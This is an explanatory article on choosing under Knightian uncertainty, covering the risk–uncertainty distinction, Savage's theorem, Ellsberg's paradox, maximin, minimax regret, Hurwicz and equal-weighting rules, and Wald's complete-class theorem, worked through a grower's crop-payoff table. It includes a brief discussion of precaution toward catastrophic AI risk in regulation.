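# Robust and Knightian optimisation: choosing well when options cannot be scored without a prior

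## Why an option may have no score without a prior

Robust and Knightian optimisation is the study of how to pick the best option when each option's result depends on unknown facts and nothing justifies one particular set of probabilities for those facts. Economists, statisticians and operations researchers (who apply mathematics to planning problems) have all built methods for it, mostly since the middle of the twentieth century. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. "Robust" describes a decision that still turns out acceptably when the facts are unfavourable.

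To optimise, in the everyday sense, is to score every option with a single number and take the option with the highest score. A shopper comparing the prices of identical kettles can do this easily. It is harder when an option leads to different results in different circumstances, because the option then has a list of numbers, one for each set of circumstances, and somebody has to decide how to combine them into a single score.

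### Options, states and payoffs

Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, describes the standard way to write down such a problem. A state, s, is one complete way the unknown facts could be. An option, a, is something the person can choose. The payoff u(a, s) measures how good the result is if the person picks a and the state is s. Payoffs here are what economists call utilities, numbers that can be meaningfully averaged, so 6 for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of 12 or 0. The choice does not affect which state occurs.

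Take a grower with one field, who must sow one crop before knowing whether the summer will be wet, mixed or dry.

| | Wet | Mixed | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Crop B | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Crop C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a neighbour suggests a fourth crop, D, which would pay 12, 4 and 2. The grower can turn it down at once, because B pays at least as much in every state and more in two of them. Decision theorists say that B dominates D. Whatever probabilities the grower gave the three summers, B's average would be at least as high as D's. Dominance covers exactly those rankings that hold under every set of probabilities, because if one crop paid less than another in even a single state, a grower who felt sure of that state would prefer the other crop.

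It does not rank any of A, B and C above another, because A does best and C worst in a wet summer, and the order reverses in the other two.

To get further, the grower needs weights for the columns. The usual choice is a prior, which gives each state s a probability p(s) before any evidence about this particular summer comes in. A crop's score is then its expected payoff, the sum of its payoffs after each is multiplied by the probability of its state. With equal probabilities, A scores 7, B about 6.67 and C 6. If the probability of a wet summer is instead 0.2 and the other two states get 0.4 each, the ranking reverses even though the payoffs are unchanged: A scores 0.2 × 18 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, B scores 5.4, and C still scores 6.

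A small change of opinion can change which option is best. If the grower always splits the remaining probability equally between mixed and dry, C is best when the chance of a wet summer is below about 0.263, and A is best when it is above about 0.286. B is best only between those values, and few people could defend a guess about the weather to within two percentage points.

Equal probabilities depend on how one divides up the states, so they are not a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. Suppose the grower divides dry summers into hot ones and cool ones, which makes no difference to any payoff. Equal weights over the four states give dry summers a total probability of one half, and the scores become 5.25 for A, 5.5 for B and 6 for C. C moves from last to first only because the grower split one state in two. The economist John Maynard Keynes had shown that the principle of indifference,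 the rule behind equal weights, leads to contradictions in its usual form, as the mathematician Ramsey (1922) acknowledged in *Mr Keynes on Probability*.

### Risk and uncertainty

Whether the grower can justify such weights depends on where they would come from. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three sources. One can calculate the probabilities for a die because its faces are alike. An insurer cannot calculate the chance of a fire that way but can count how often buildings of a given class burn. The third source is a person's own estimate, with no class of similar cases behind it. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his works, a decision so nearly unique that there are too few like it to tabulate. Knight used "risk" for cases where calculation or counting gives the distribution of outcomes, and "uncertainty" for cases where neither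 does.

Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty to explain profit. A business that knows how often its ventures fail can pool the losses and treat them as a fixed cost, like rent, so profit can come only from what it cannot measure. Knight was much less sure that the distinction should change anyone's decisions. In a single isolated case, he wrote, there is "no difference for conduct" between the two, because the person turns an opinion into a fraction and treats it like any other odds. Someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as though the chances were equal. Knight qualified this, since people seldom face a case entirely on its own and their errors partly cancel over a lifetime. Still, later writers who use his name go further than he did when they treat missing probabilities as a reason to choose differently.

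Keynes had a more radical doubt. On his theory, as the philosopher Broad (1922) explained it, one can put a number on a probability only where the possibilities split into exhaustive, exclusive and equally probable alternatives, which happens in games of chance and in little else. Ramsey was unpersuaded, and compared the idea to giving a mountain a "non-numerical height" because mist hides it. His point was that failing to measure a thing does not show that there is nothing to measure. But a mountain has a height whether or not anyone looks at it, while Keynes and Ramsey disagreed about whether a degree of belief exists before anyone has grounds for it.

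Keynes later gave examples in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and life expectancy is only slightly so. The price of copper twenty years ahead and the prospect of a European war are uncertain, and of such matters he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that practical people have to act anyway, and behave as if they had weighed each outcome by its probability. He called the weather "only moderately uncertain", and a grower with a century of rainfall records would have something close to an insurer's probabilities. The crop table is a case of Knightian uncertainty only because we assume that such records are missing or no longer apply, as might happen if the valley is newly settled or its climate has shifted.

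### Savage's theorem

The best-known argument for using a prior regardless comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 completed a line of work that Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had begun. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) traces the history. Ramsey and de Finetti proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets the person would accept. They argued that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

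Savage began with seven postulates about a person's preferences between options, and assumed no probabilities. One postulate is that the person can compare any two options and that these preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, which he called the sure-thing principle, is that if two options give the same result in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. If two crops would both pay 2 in a dry summer, a grower who prefers one of them should still prefer it after learning that both would pay 9 instead.

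Savage proved from the seven postulates that the person behaves as if they had one probability distribution over the states and one utility function, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. The distribution is unique, so an observer could in principle work it out from the person's choices.

Anyone who refuses to have a prior must give up at least one of the seven postulates, each of which looks sensible on its own. But the theorem derives the prior from preferences. A grower who already knows how she ranks every conceivable bet on the summer can read her probabilities off that ranking. A grower who is undecided between A and C does not have the ranking yet, and the theorem cannot supply it. Priors of one third and 0.2 for a wet summer are both compatible with all seven postulates, but she would sow A with one and C with the other.

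Gilboa and Marinacci also complain that the postulates may convince a person that she ought to have a probability without helping her find it. They describe two seventy-year-old smokers, John and Lisa, who enter their test results into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. John's estimated chance of developing the disease within ten years ranges from 25 to 53 percent, and Lisa's from 11 to 27 percent. These estimates are based on many largely independent medical cases. Past financial crises and revolutions are few and influence one another, so they provide much less evidence for estimating the probability of another.

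Consistent beliefs can also be unreasonable. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. He fails his exams. Because he gave zero probability to being ordinary, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to see the depth of his ideas, and he may still satisfy all of Savage's postulates. A defender of Savage can answer that the theorem is only about consistency, and that evidence will in time correct a prior that rules nothing out. That is a fair answer for people who will see plenty of evidence before they have to act, but the grower has to sow before that evidence arrives.

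### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) challenged the postulates by looking for situations in which sensible people, after thinking it over, would not want to obey them. One uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in a proportion the bettor isn't told. The bettor draws one ball and chooses twice, once between the first two bets below and once between the last two.

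| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Suppose such a person had a prior, with probabilities r, b and y for the three colours. Every bet has the same two prizes, so maximising expected utility means choosing the bet with the better chance of winning $100. Preferring red to black then implies that r > b, while preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r. No prior can satisfy both conditions. This contradiction doesn't depend on the number of red balls or on the person's attitude to money.

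The postulate these choices violate is the sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, $0 in one pair and $100 in the other, so under the principle that payoff should not affect which bet people prefer. It does, because people choose the bet with the known chance of winning both times. A bet on red has a chance of exactly one third, while the chance for black could be anything from zero to two thirds. When yellow also wins, the bet that includes black has a chance of exactly two thirds, while the one that includes red could have anything from one third to certainty. A rule that compares only worst outcomes cannot explain these choices, since any of the four bets may pay nothing, but a rule that uses a set of priors can.

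Ellsberg's own evidence was informal. He put the choices to colleagues, many of them at seminars. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) recounts the results. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the postulates. Savage himself broke them, and still stood by his choices when Ellsberg last tested him. A minority preferred the bets with unknown chances both times, which fits no single prior either. Hill notes that later experiments confirmed the usual tendency to prefer known chances.

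The usual choices may still be a mistake. A Bayesian, who holds that probabilities should represent every uncertainty, can argue that the bettor has no more reason to expect black than yellow. Each should therefore have a probability of one third, which makes the two bets in each pair equally good. The bettor can also toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. The chance of winning is then one third whatever the proportion of black to yellow, the same as for red. Gilboa and Marinacci, who discuss both arguments for a simpler urn with two colours, think the elegance of Ellsberg's experiments is misleading because an urn's symmetry makes a prior tempting. Wet, mixed and dry summers have no such symmetry, so a grower who wants to use the Bayesian's argument has to find some other basis for the probabilities.

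### Four kinds of ignorance

The crop table can fail to give scores for different reasons, and the remedy depends on which reason applies. In ordinary risk, only the state is unknown. With good rainfall records, for example, the grower would still not know which summer was coming, but could use the records to weight the possible summers and score each crop by its expected payoff.

Without the records, the grower also does not know the probabilities. The payoff table is complete, but nobody can say how much weight each column should get. Knight's manufacturer is in the same position, as is Ellsberg's bettor for two of the three colours. The grower can still use rules that need no weights, such as choosing the crop whose worst payoff is best.

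The grower may also be unsure of the numbers in the table because the objective itself is unknown. Knight observed that consumers do not order their goods far in advance, mainly because a consumer does not know "what he will want, and how much, and how badly". A grower who cannot tell whether the household will be short of cash or of food next winter has two candidate tables, and no crop has a score until the grower combines them. One way to do this follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who treated a player's unknown utilities as another outcome of chance. Three summers and two possible objectives then make six states in a single table. Gilboa and colleagues call Harsanyi's move trivial but brilliant. However, the grower now needs a prior over six columns instead of three, and a common unit for cash and food.

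The grower is worst placed when the table lacks a column because nobody has thought of some possible state. Knight allowed for events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Suppose a blight unknown to science attacks crop B and spares the rest. Even the easy rejection of the neighbour's crop D then fails, because D pays more than B in that state. Dominance holds only relative to the states listed. The grower could add a column headed "something else", but would have no payoffs to put in it.

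Savage's theory has no such gap, because he defined a state as resolving all uncertainty, so a full list of states leaves nothing out. Gilboa and colleagues accept this as the most elegant way to think about uncertainty, but ask how anyone could assign probabilities to such a list. Any evidence that might guide the choice of a prior is already part of what the states describe, so the prior has to express what the person believed before having that evidence, when there was nothing to base it on.

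## Worst-case, regret and optimism-weighted rules

Around 1950, statisticians and economists proposed the best-known rules that need only the payoff table. Four became standard, and each of the three crops is the best choice under at least one of them.

### Four rules applied to the crops

The statistician Abraham Wald scored each option by its worst payoff. The worst payoffs are 0 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C, so a grower who follows Wald sows C. The rule is called maximin because it maximises the minimum payoff (statisticians, who often write their tables in losses, call it minimax). Its attraction is that it guarantees the grower at least 6 whatever the summer, while neither A nor B guarantees more than 2.

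In a wet summer, though, the grower would wish she had sown A, which pays 18. In 1951 Savage, who three years later published the theorem in favour of priors, suggested scoring options by shortfalls of this sort. The regret of option a in state s is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff of a:

r(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)

The best payoffs in the three summers are 18, 6 and 6, which gives these regrets.

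| | Wet | Mixed | Dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Crop B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Crop C | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Under minimax regret the grower picks the crop whose largest regret is smallest, which is B. B never falls short of the best crop by more than 5, though it isn't the best in any summer. (Learning theorists add up regret over many rounds, which is a different quantity.) TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, recommends minimax regret to elected officials, who may have to justify a decision after everyone knows the outcome.

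Both rules are cautious. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize, made the amount of caution adjustable. He set out his rule in 1951 in short notes for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. An option's score is

H(a) = h × (best payoff of a) + (1 − h) × (worst payoff of a)

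where h, a number between 0 and 1, measures optimism. At h = 0 the rule is maximin, and at h = 1 only the best payoffs count. A scores 18h, B scores 2 + 11h and C scores 6 at every h, so C is best when h is below 1/3 and A is best above that. B never comes first. The grower can find her own h by comparing a gamble with a sure thing. If a crop that might pay anything from 0 to 18 seems to her exactly as good as a certain 6, her h is 1/3.

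An option's score under Hurwicz's rule depends only on its best and worst payoffs. With a hundred states, an option that pays 1 in ninety-nine of them and 0 in the last gets the same score at every h as one that pays 0 in those ninety-nine and 1 in the last. Most people would want the first option, but they must be assuming that the truth is more likely to lie among ninety-nine states than in one. Someone who knew nothing about the probabilities would have no grounds for that assumption.

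Equal weighting, usually named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, leads the grower to sow A, as before. It belongs with the other rules only because it needs nothing beyond the table, and in every other respect it is a prior. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls it essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to think one state likelier than another is not a reason to think them equally likely.

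Splitting dry summers into two states reversed the ranking under equal weights, but it doesn't affect maximin, because the duplicate column contains no new payoffs. For the same reason, it doesn't change the largest regrets or the Hurwicz scores.

### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose a seed merchant offers the grower crop E, which pays 20 in a mixed summer and nothing in a wet or dry one. E raises the best payoff in a mixed summer from 6 to 20, so every other crop's regret in a mixed summer rises by 14. The largest regrets are now 17 for A, 15 for B, 14 for C and 18 for E. The grower therefore switches from B to C, which now has the smallest maximum regret, even though E has the largest.

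The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection to the rule. Adding E doesn't change what B or C would pay in any summer, and we can suppose it gives the grower no new evidence about the weather. Yet a merchant with surplus C seed could sell it just by adding E to the catalogue.

A defender can reply that E changes how much the grower misses by sowing B. In a mixed summer, B used to fall 1 short of the best available crop and now falls 15 short. A minister who will face an inquiry, or a fund manager whose clients compare her with her rivals, will later be judged partly on the options she turned down.

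That is true of the minister, but it suggests that her table was incomplete. Payoffs are supposed to include everything the person cares about, so if she expects blame for missed opportunities, that blame should lower her payoffs. A grower who cares only about the harvest has no such blame to include, so switching from B to C looks like a mistake for her.

One could try to repair the rule by comparing options two at a time, so that a third can't interfere, but the comparisons can then go round in a circle. Suppose crop A pays 3, 1 and 0 in the three summers, crop B pays 0, 3 and 1, and crop C pays 1, 0 and 3. When only A and B are compared, A's largest regret is 2 and B's is 3, so A beats B. By the same arithmetic B beats C and C beats A, so the grower has no best crop.

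### Milnor's axioms

Someone can always invent another table like these in which a given rule chooses badly. The mathematician John Milnor instead studied the rules through axioms, general requirements that a good rule ought to meet. He did this in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a memorandum for the research organisation RAND that he published in 1954.

All four rules satisfy the most basic requirements. Their rankings do not depend on the names or order of the rows and columns (symmetry). An option with a higher payoff than another in every state ranks above it, and multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The rules differ on four further requirements.

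| Requirement | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz (h above 0) | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction: a new option does not change how the old ones rank | Meets | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Bonus invariance: adding the same amount to every payoff in one state changes nothing | Fails | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Column duplication: listing a state twice changes nothing | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
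| Convexity: tossing a coin between two equally good options is no worse than either | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets |

Minimax regret violates row adjunction and equal weighting violates column duplication, as the crop E and split summer examples respectively show. TU Delft mistakenly lists column duplication among the axioms that every rule obeys.

Maximin fails bonus invariance. Suppose the grower must pay a drainage charge worth 20 in a wet summer, whatever she has sown. The wet payoffs fall to −2 for A, −7 for B and −14 for C, and these are now each crop's worst payoff. Under maximin she switches from C to A to avoid the −14. But A's advantage over C in a wet summer is still 12, as it was before the charge. This weakens the defence that a committed user of maximin would give, which is that she now has good reason to be more afraid of wet summers.

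Hurwicz's rule has the same trouble with bonuses, and it can also score a coin toss between two options lower than either option. Suppose one crop pays 12 in a wet summer and 0 otherwise, and another pays 12 in a mixed summer and 0 otherwise. At h = 1/2 each scores 6. A grower who tosses a coin between them has an average payoff of 6 in a wet summer, 6 in a mixed one and 0 in a dry one, which scores only 3, even though she is certain to sow a crop that scores 6.

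No rule can meet row adjunction, bonus invariance and column duplication together with the basic requirements. A short calculation shows why.

Suppose three crops pay (4, 2, 0), (0, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 4). The same three payoffs move along one place each time, so by symmetry the crops must rank equally. Adding 2 to every wet payoff and subtracting 2 from every mixed one changes the payoffs to (6, 0, 0), (2, 2, 2) and (4, −2, 4). By bonus invariance, the crops still rank equally, so (6, 0, 0) is exactly as good as a sure 2.

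The same steps work for crops that pay (0, 2, 4), (4, 0, 2) and (2, 4, 0), this time adding 4 to the mixed payoffs and 2 to the dry ones. The results include (0, 6, 6) and (4, 4, 4), so (0, 6, 6) is as good as a sure 4. A sure 4 is better than a sure 2. Row adjunction lets these comparisons carry over from one set of crops to another, so (0, 6, 6) must beat (6, 0, 0).

But for these two crops, the mixed and dry columns are identical. By column duplication, the grower can merge them, leaving (0, 6) and (6, 0), which rank equally by symmetry. Together, the requirements imply that the two crops both do and do not rank equally, so the grower has to give up at least one requirement.

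Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which requirement to drop. TU Delft gives the most weight to row adjunction, less to bonus invariance and none to column duplication, and so favours equal weighting. That makes sense when the states are natural units, like the six faces of a die. The grower has no natural way to divide summers, so column duplication is probably the hardest of the three for her to give up.

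### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

Maximin's guarantee requires giving up the most when the worst case is unlikely. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but he has to fly there the next day to take it, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome is a poor job if he stays and death if he flies, so under maximin he stays, however safe the plane and however good the job. By the same reasoning, he could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

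Harsanyi attributed the problem to maximin's lack of continuity. A crash should have less and less influence on the decision as its probability approaches zero, but under maximin it has full influence as long as it is possible.

The same objection applies to the other rules. The job table has one column for a crash and another for a safe flight, but it doesn't show which is more likely. If death is bad enough, the man stays in New York under minimax regret, and also under Hurwicz's rule at any h below 1. Equal weighting assigns a crash a probability of one half.

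Harsanyi was arguing against the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asks which institutions people would agree on if they did not know what place they would have in society. Rawls argued that they would use maximin, and so would judge each arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. He did not propose the rule for choices like the New Yorker's. As Sunstein summarises him, maximin suits situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little for anything above the minimum that maximin secures, and would find the bad outcomes of the other options almost impossible to accept. The New Yorker does not meet the first two conditions, because he knows that crashes are rare and badly wants the Chicago job.

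Harsanyi answered this too, arguing that maximin gives sensible advice only where maximising expected utility would give nearly the same advice. The crop table partly supports him. A grower who cared little for anything above 6 would value A's wet-summer harvest at perhaps 7 rather than 18. A could then beat C only if the chance of a wet summer were above three quarters, so she would prefer C under most priors anyway. In such a case, maximin lets her decide without arguing about the prior.

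In Harsanyi's own version of Rawls's thought experiment, the chooser has a probability of 1/n of being each person in a society of n people. Someone who maximises expected utility then prefers the society with the highest average utility. To contrast this with Rawls's principle, Harsanyi described two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. On Rawls's principle the cancer patient gets the drug, because he is worse off. Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is for the basic structure of society and was never meant for small-scale cases like a doctor's choice of patient. Harsanyi found this reply inept, since a health service that divides its budget between hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice.

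This part of the dispute may not be about decision rules. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi began from different moral ideals. Rawls kept probabilities out in order to model people as autonomous and as owing each other something in return, while Harsanyi used equal chances to express impersonality. Harsanyi himself accepted that the 1/n weights can be read as a moral principle that gives everyone's interests the same weight, and not only as a guess made in ignorance. Read that way, equal weighting avoids the problem of the split summer, because people are already separate individuals, but a grower can't use a moral reason for counting people equally to decide how to count summers.

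Harsanyi did see a use for maximin as an approximation. Economists studying optimal income tax rates can apply it without knowing exactly how much people at each income value extra money. If such a study put the top rate at 50 percent, someone who wanted to maximise average utility could conclude that the right rate was at most 50 percent, and probably a little lower.

### Maximin in regulation

Regulators face the grower's problem on a larger scale when a new technology may do great harm and nobody knows how likely that is. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, judged the rule bad for regulation in general because it would probably make people worse off, but he listed four conditions that make it attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours preventing the worst case, because it is either fairly likely or sufficiently terrible, so maximin and expected value agree, as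 Harsanyi would have predicted. A third is that the probabilities have "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more common than usual. Only the fourth, Knightian uncertainty, leaves the regulator without probabilities.

Even then a regulator may not need maximin. In his 2024 article Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but the rule is worth having because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. This is dominance again, here called breakeven analysis. It stops working when the harms of a technology might be anything from nothing to human extinction and the benefits anything from nothing to trillions of dollars.

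The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted Rawls's three features into a precautionary principle. In his illustration, one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. With no probabilities to go on, few people would risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner thought climate change had the same features, since the cost of stabilising emissions was manageable compared with the possible damage.

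Sunstein doubts that real cases are so convenient. If avoiding a catastrophe costs almost nothing, everybody will agree to avoid it, and the principle is close to trivial. Serious cuts in emissions would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty, so regulators cannot care "very little" about what they give up. He also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and some lesser harms, a few of them 90 percent likely, all expensive to prevent. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the harms that are very likely to happen.

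Economists have long complained that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of the worst outcome. Sunstein thinks this is wrong, because attitudes to risk concern known probabilities and under Knightian uncertainty there are none. His reply answers the usual form of the complaint, but one can also make the complaint without probabilities. If A's wet-summer payoff rose from 18 to 18 million, the grower would still sow C under maximin, because C's worst payoff is 6 and A's is 0. Sunstein's example of the society that spends its whole budget on one hazard supports much the same objection.

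Sunstein takes more seriously the point that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that the chance of disaster is between 1 and 5 percent. Rules for choosing with a range of probabilities apply the worst case to the distributions rather than to the states. Still, he holds that we are living with some cases of pure uncertainty.

Sunstein's advice for those cases is to ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much one gives up by avoiding it. Suppose one policy has a best result of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. Sunstein finds that choice attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but if it hardly matters he would let the larger gain decide. This is close to Hurwicz's rule, which, if the numbers are taken at face value, selects the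 riskier policy whenever h, the weight on the best outcome, is above 1/6. Sunstein offers no method for setting the weight on the better outcome, and says that decision theory cannot supply the judgement in the hardest cases.

Artificial intelligence is one of his recurring examples. He asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for an answer. The worst case is terrible and cannot be given a probability, which favours maximin. But he also says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and losses that large are his main reason for rejecting maximin elsewhere. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable for AI, as for pandemics and climate change, where the threat is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If we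 take too many precautions, he adds, "so be it". This is hard to reconcile with his warnings about lost benefits, unless he means measures that reduce the danger and keep most of the benefits.

An article in Lawfare goes further and calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants a maximin strategy. It limits the strategy to technologies that create a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, much as Gardiner limits his principle to credible threats. Some such limit is necessary, because anyone can imagine a disaster that would follow from almost any policy, including a ban. But as Sunstein points out about Gardiner's principle, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability. A regulator with no probabilities at all therefore cannot decide which disasters to consider.

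## Whether a rule without a prior hides one

A Bayesian can argue that anyone who chooses by maximin or minimax regret relies on unstated probabilities, much as the regulator does when dismissing disasters as unrealistic.

1. Nobody should choose an option if another option, or a lottery over the other options, pays at least as much in every state and more in some.
2. Every option that passes this test has the highest expected payoff under at least one prior.
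3. So a sensible person who uses no prior still chooses something that a person with a prior could have chosen.
4. To choose as a person with a certain prior would choose is, in effect, to have that prior.

Wald proved the claim about expected payoffs in the 1940s. The weakest part of the argument is its last step, the inference from what a person chooses to what she believes.

### Least-favourable priors

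Imagine that the grower is playing against an opponent who picks the summer in order to hurt her. She may choose a lottery x over the crops, for instance by rolling a die. The opponent may choose a lottery p over the summers, which has the same mathematical form as a prior. Write U(x, p) for her expected payoff. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both sides have finitely many choices to randomise over, then

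max_x min_p U(x, p) = min_p max_x U(x, p)

This is the minimax theorem. The left side is the most the grower can guarantee herself if the opponent sees her lottery before choosing his. The right side is the least he can hold her to if she sees his lottery before choosing hers. The left side can't be larger, because choosing second is never a disadvantage. Von Neumann showed that the two sides are equal, and v is their common value.

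A prior p* that achieves the minimum on the right is called least favourable, because no other prior makes the best available expected payoff lower. Let x* be the grower's maximin lottery. It pays at least v on average in every state, so its expected payoff under p* is at least v. No option has an expected payoff above v under p*, so x* achieves exactly v and is a best choice for someone who holds p* as a prior.

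In the crop table, lotteries don't help a grower who follows maximin, because no crop pays more than 6 in a mixed summer and C already guarantees 6. One least-favourable prior is the earlier one, which gives probability 0.2 to a wet summer, 0.4 to a mixed one and 0.4 to a dry one. Hult proves in lecture notes on decision theory that if an option is best under some prior, and does no worse in any state than its own average under that prior, then the option is maximin and the prior is least favourable. C meets both conditions because it ranks first under this prior and pays 6 in every summer.

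The same reasoning works for regret. The best single crop was B, with a largest regret of 5, but a lottery that gives A a chance of 2/3 and C a chance of 1/3 has expected regrets of 4, 2 and 4. The matching prior is (1/3, 0, 2/3), under which A and C both have an expected regret of 4 and B has about 4.33, so the lottery passes Hult's check. Under a fixed prior, ranking crops by expected regret is the same as ranking them by expected payoff, because every crop's regret is measured from the same best payoffs. So someone who held this prior and maximised expected utility could also choose the lottery.

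### The complete-class theorem

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, if a procedure is not best under any prior, some procedure that is best under a prior does at least as well in every state. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied the case with finitely many distributions and decisions. For a payoff table with finitely many states, the result is that an option is best under some prior if no other option or lottery dominates it.

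Crop B is a good test because it isn't best in any of the three summers. To match B's 13 in a wet summer, a lottery over A and C must give A a chance of at least 7/12. To match B's 5 in a mixed summer, it must give A a chance of at most 1/3. No lottery can do both, so B is undominated and some prior must favour it. One such prior is (0.27, 0.365, 0.365), under which B scores about 6.07, C 6 and A about 5.96.

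No prior can make a crop F that pays 9, 4 and 3 the best choice. None of A, B and C dominates F, but a lottery that gives A a chance of 1/3 and C a chance of 2/3 pays 10, 5 and 4 on average, so it scores 1 more than F under every prior. The lottery's score is an average of A's and C's scores, so under each prior at least one of those two crops also beats F.

The proof is geometric. Treat each option as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the k states. Allowing lotteries fills in the space between the points and gives a convex set S, one that contains the straight line between any two of its members. Take an undominated option a, and let T be the set of all points that are better than a in every coordinate. T is convex too, and it doesn't overlap S, since any shared point would be a lottery that dominated a. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface can pass between two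 convex sets that don't overlap. In symbols, there are weights p, not all zero, and a number c such that

p · z ≤ c for every z in S, and p · t ≥ c for every t in T

None of the weights can be negative, because T extends upwards without limit in every coordinate, and moving far enough along a coordinate with a negative weight would push p · t below c. *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (Border, 2016) gives this step in general form. Since no weight is negative, we can scale the weights to add up to 1, which makes them a prior. T contains points as close to a as we like, so p · a is at least c. Since a belongs to S, p · a is also at most c. Option a therefore scores exactly c, the highest score in S.

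Wald's result needs strong assumptions when there are infinitely many states. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, explain that these concern compactness and continuity. Roughly, sequences of options and states must have limits within the problem, and payoffs must not jump. Without these assumptions, some undominated procedures are not best under any prior. Suppose a quantity could be any real number, and a statistician must estimate it from one measurement with normally distributed error. The penalty is the square of the estimate's error. Reporting the measurement is undominated. But any genuine prior would pull the estimate towards the values it made likely, so reporting the measurement is best only under an "improper" prior, which spreads an infinite total weight evenly along the number line.

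Duanmu and his co-authors restore the link between undominated procedures and priors by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If lotteries are available, an undominated procedure is best among the ordinary procedures under some prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. The result is exact, but nobody could reveal an infinitesimal weight by betting, so it is hard to see such a prior as a description of anyone's beliefs.

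### Why the coin matters

The argument needs lotteries even when there are only a few states. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, describe a variant of Ellsberg's bets in which one urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls, and another holds 100 white or black balls in unknown proportion. A bettor can bet on white from the known urn, or on either colour from the unknown one. If she follows maximin and considers only these three bets, she chooses the known urn, because it gives her a 49 percent chance of winning, while the worst case for each of the other bets is zero. No prior supports this choice, because under any prior at least one colour in the unknown urn has at least an even chance of being drawn.

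None of the three bets dominates another, but if she tosses a coin to choose a colour, as with Ellsberg's urn, she has an even chance on the unknown urn whatever it contains. This is an example of a lemma that the economist David Pearce proved in 1984. When there are finitely many states, no prior makes an option best exactly when some lottery over the options pays more than it in every state. So someone who refuses to consider lotteries can follow maximin and choose an option that no prior makes best.

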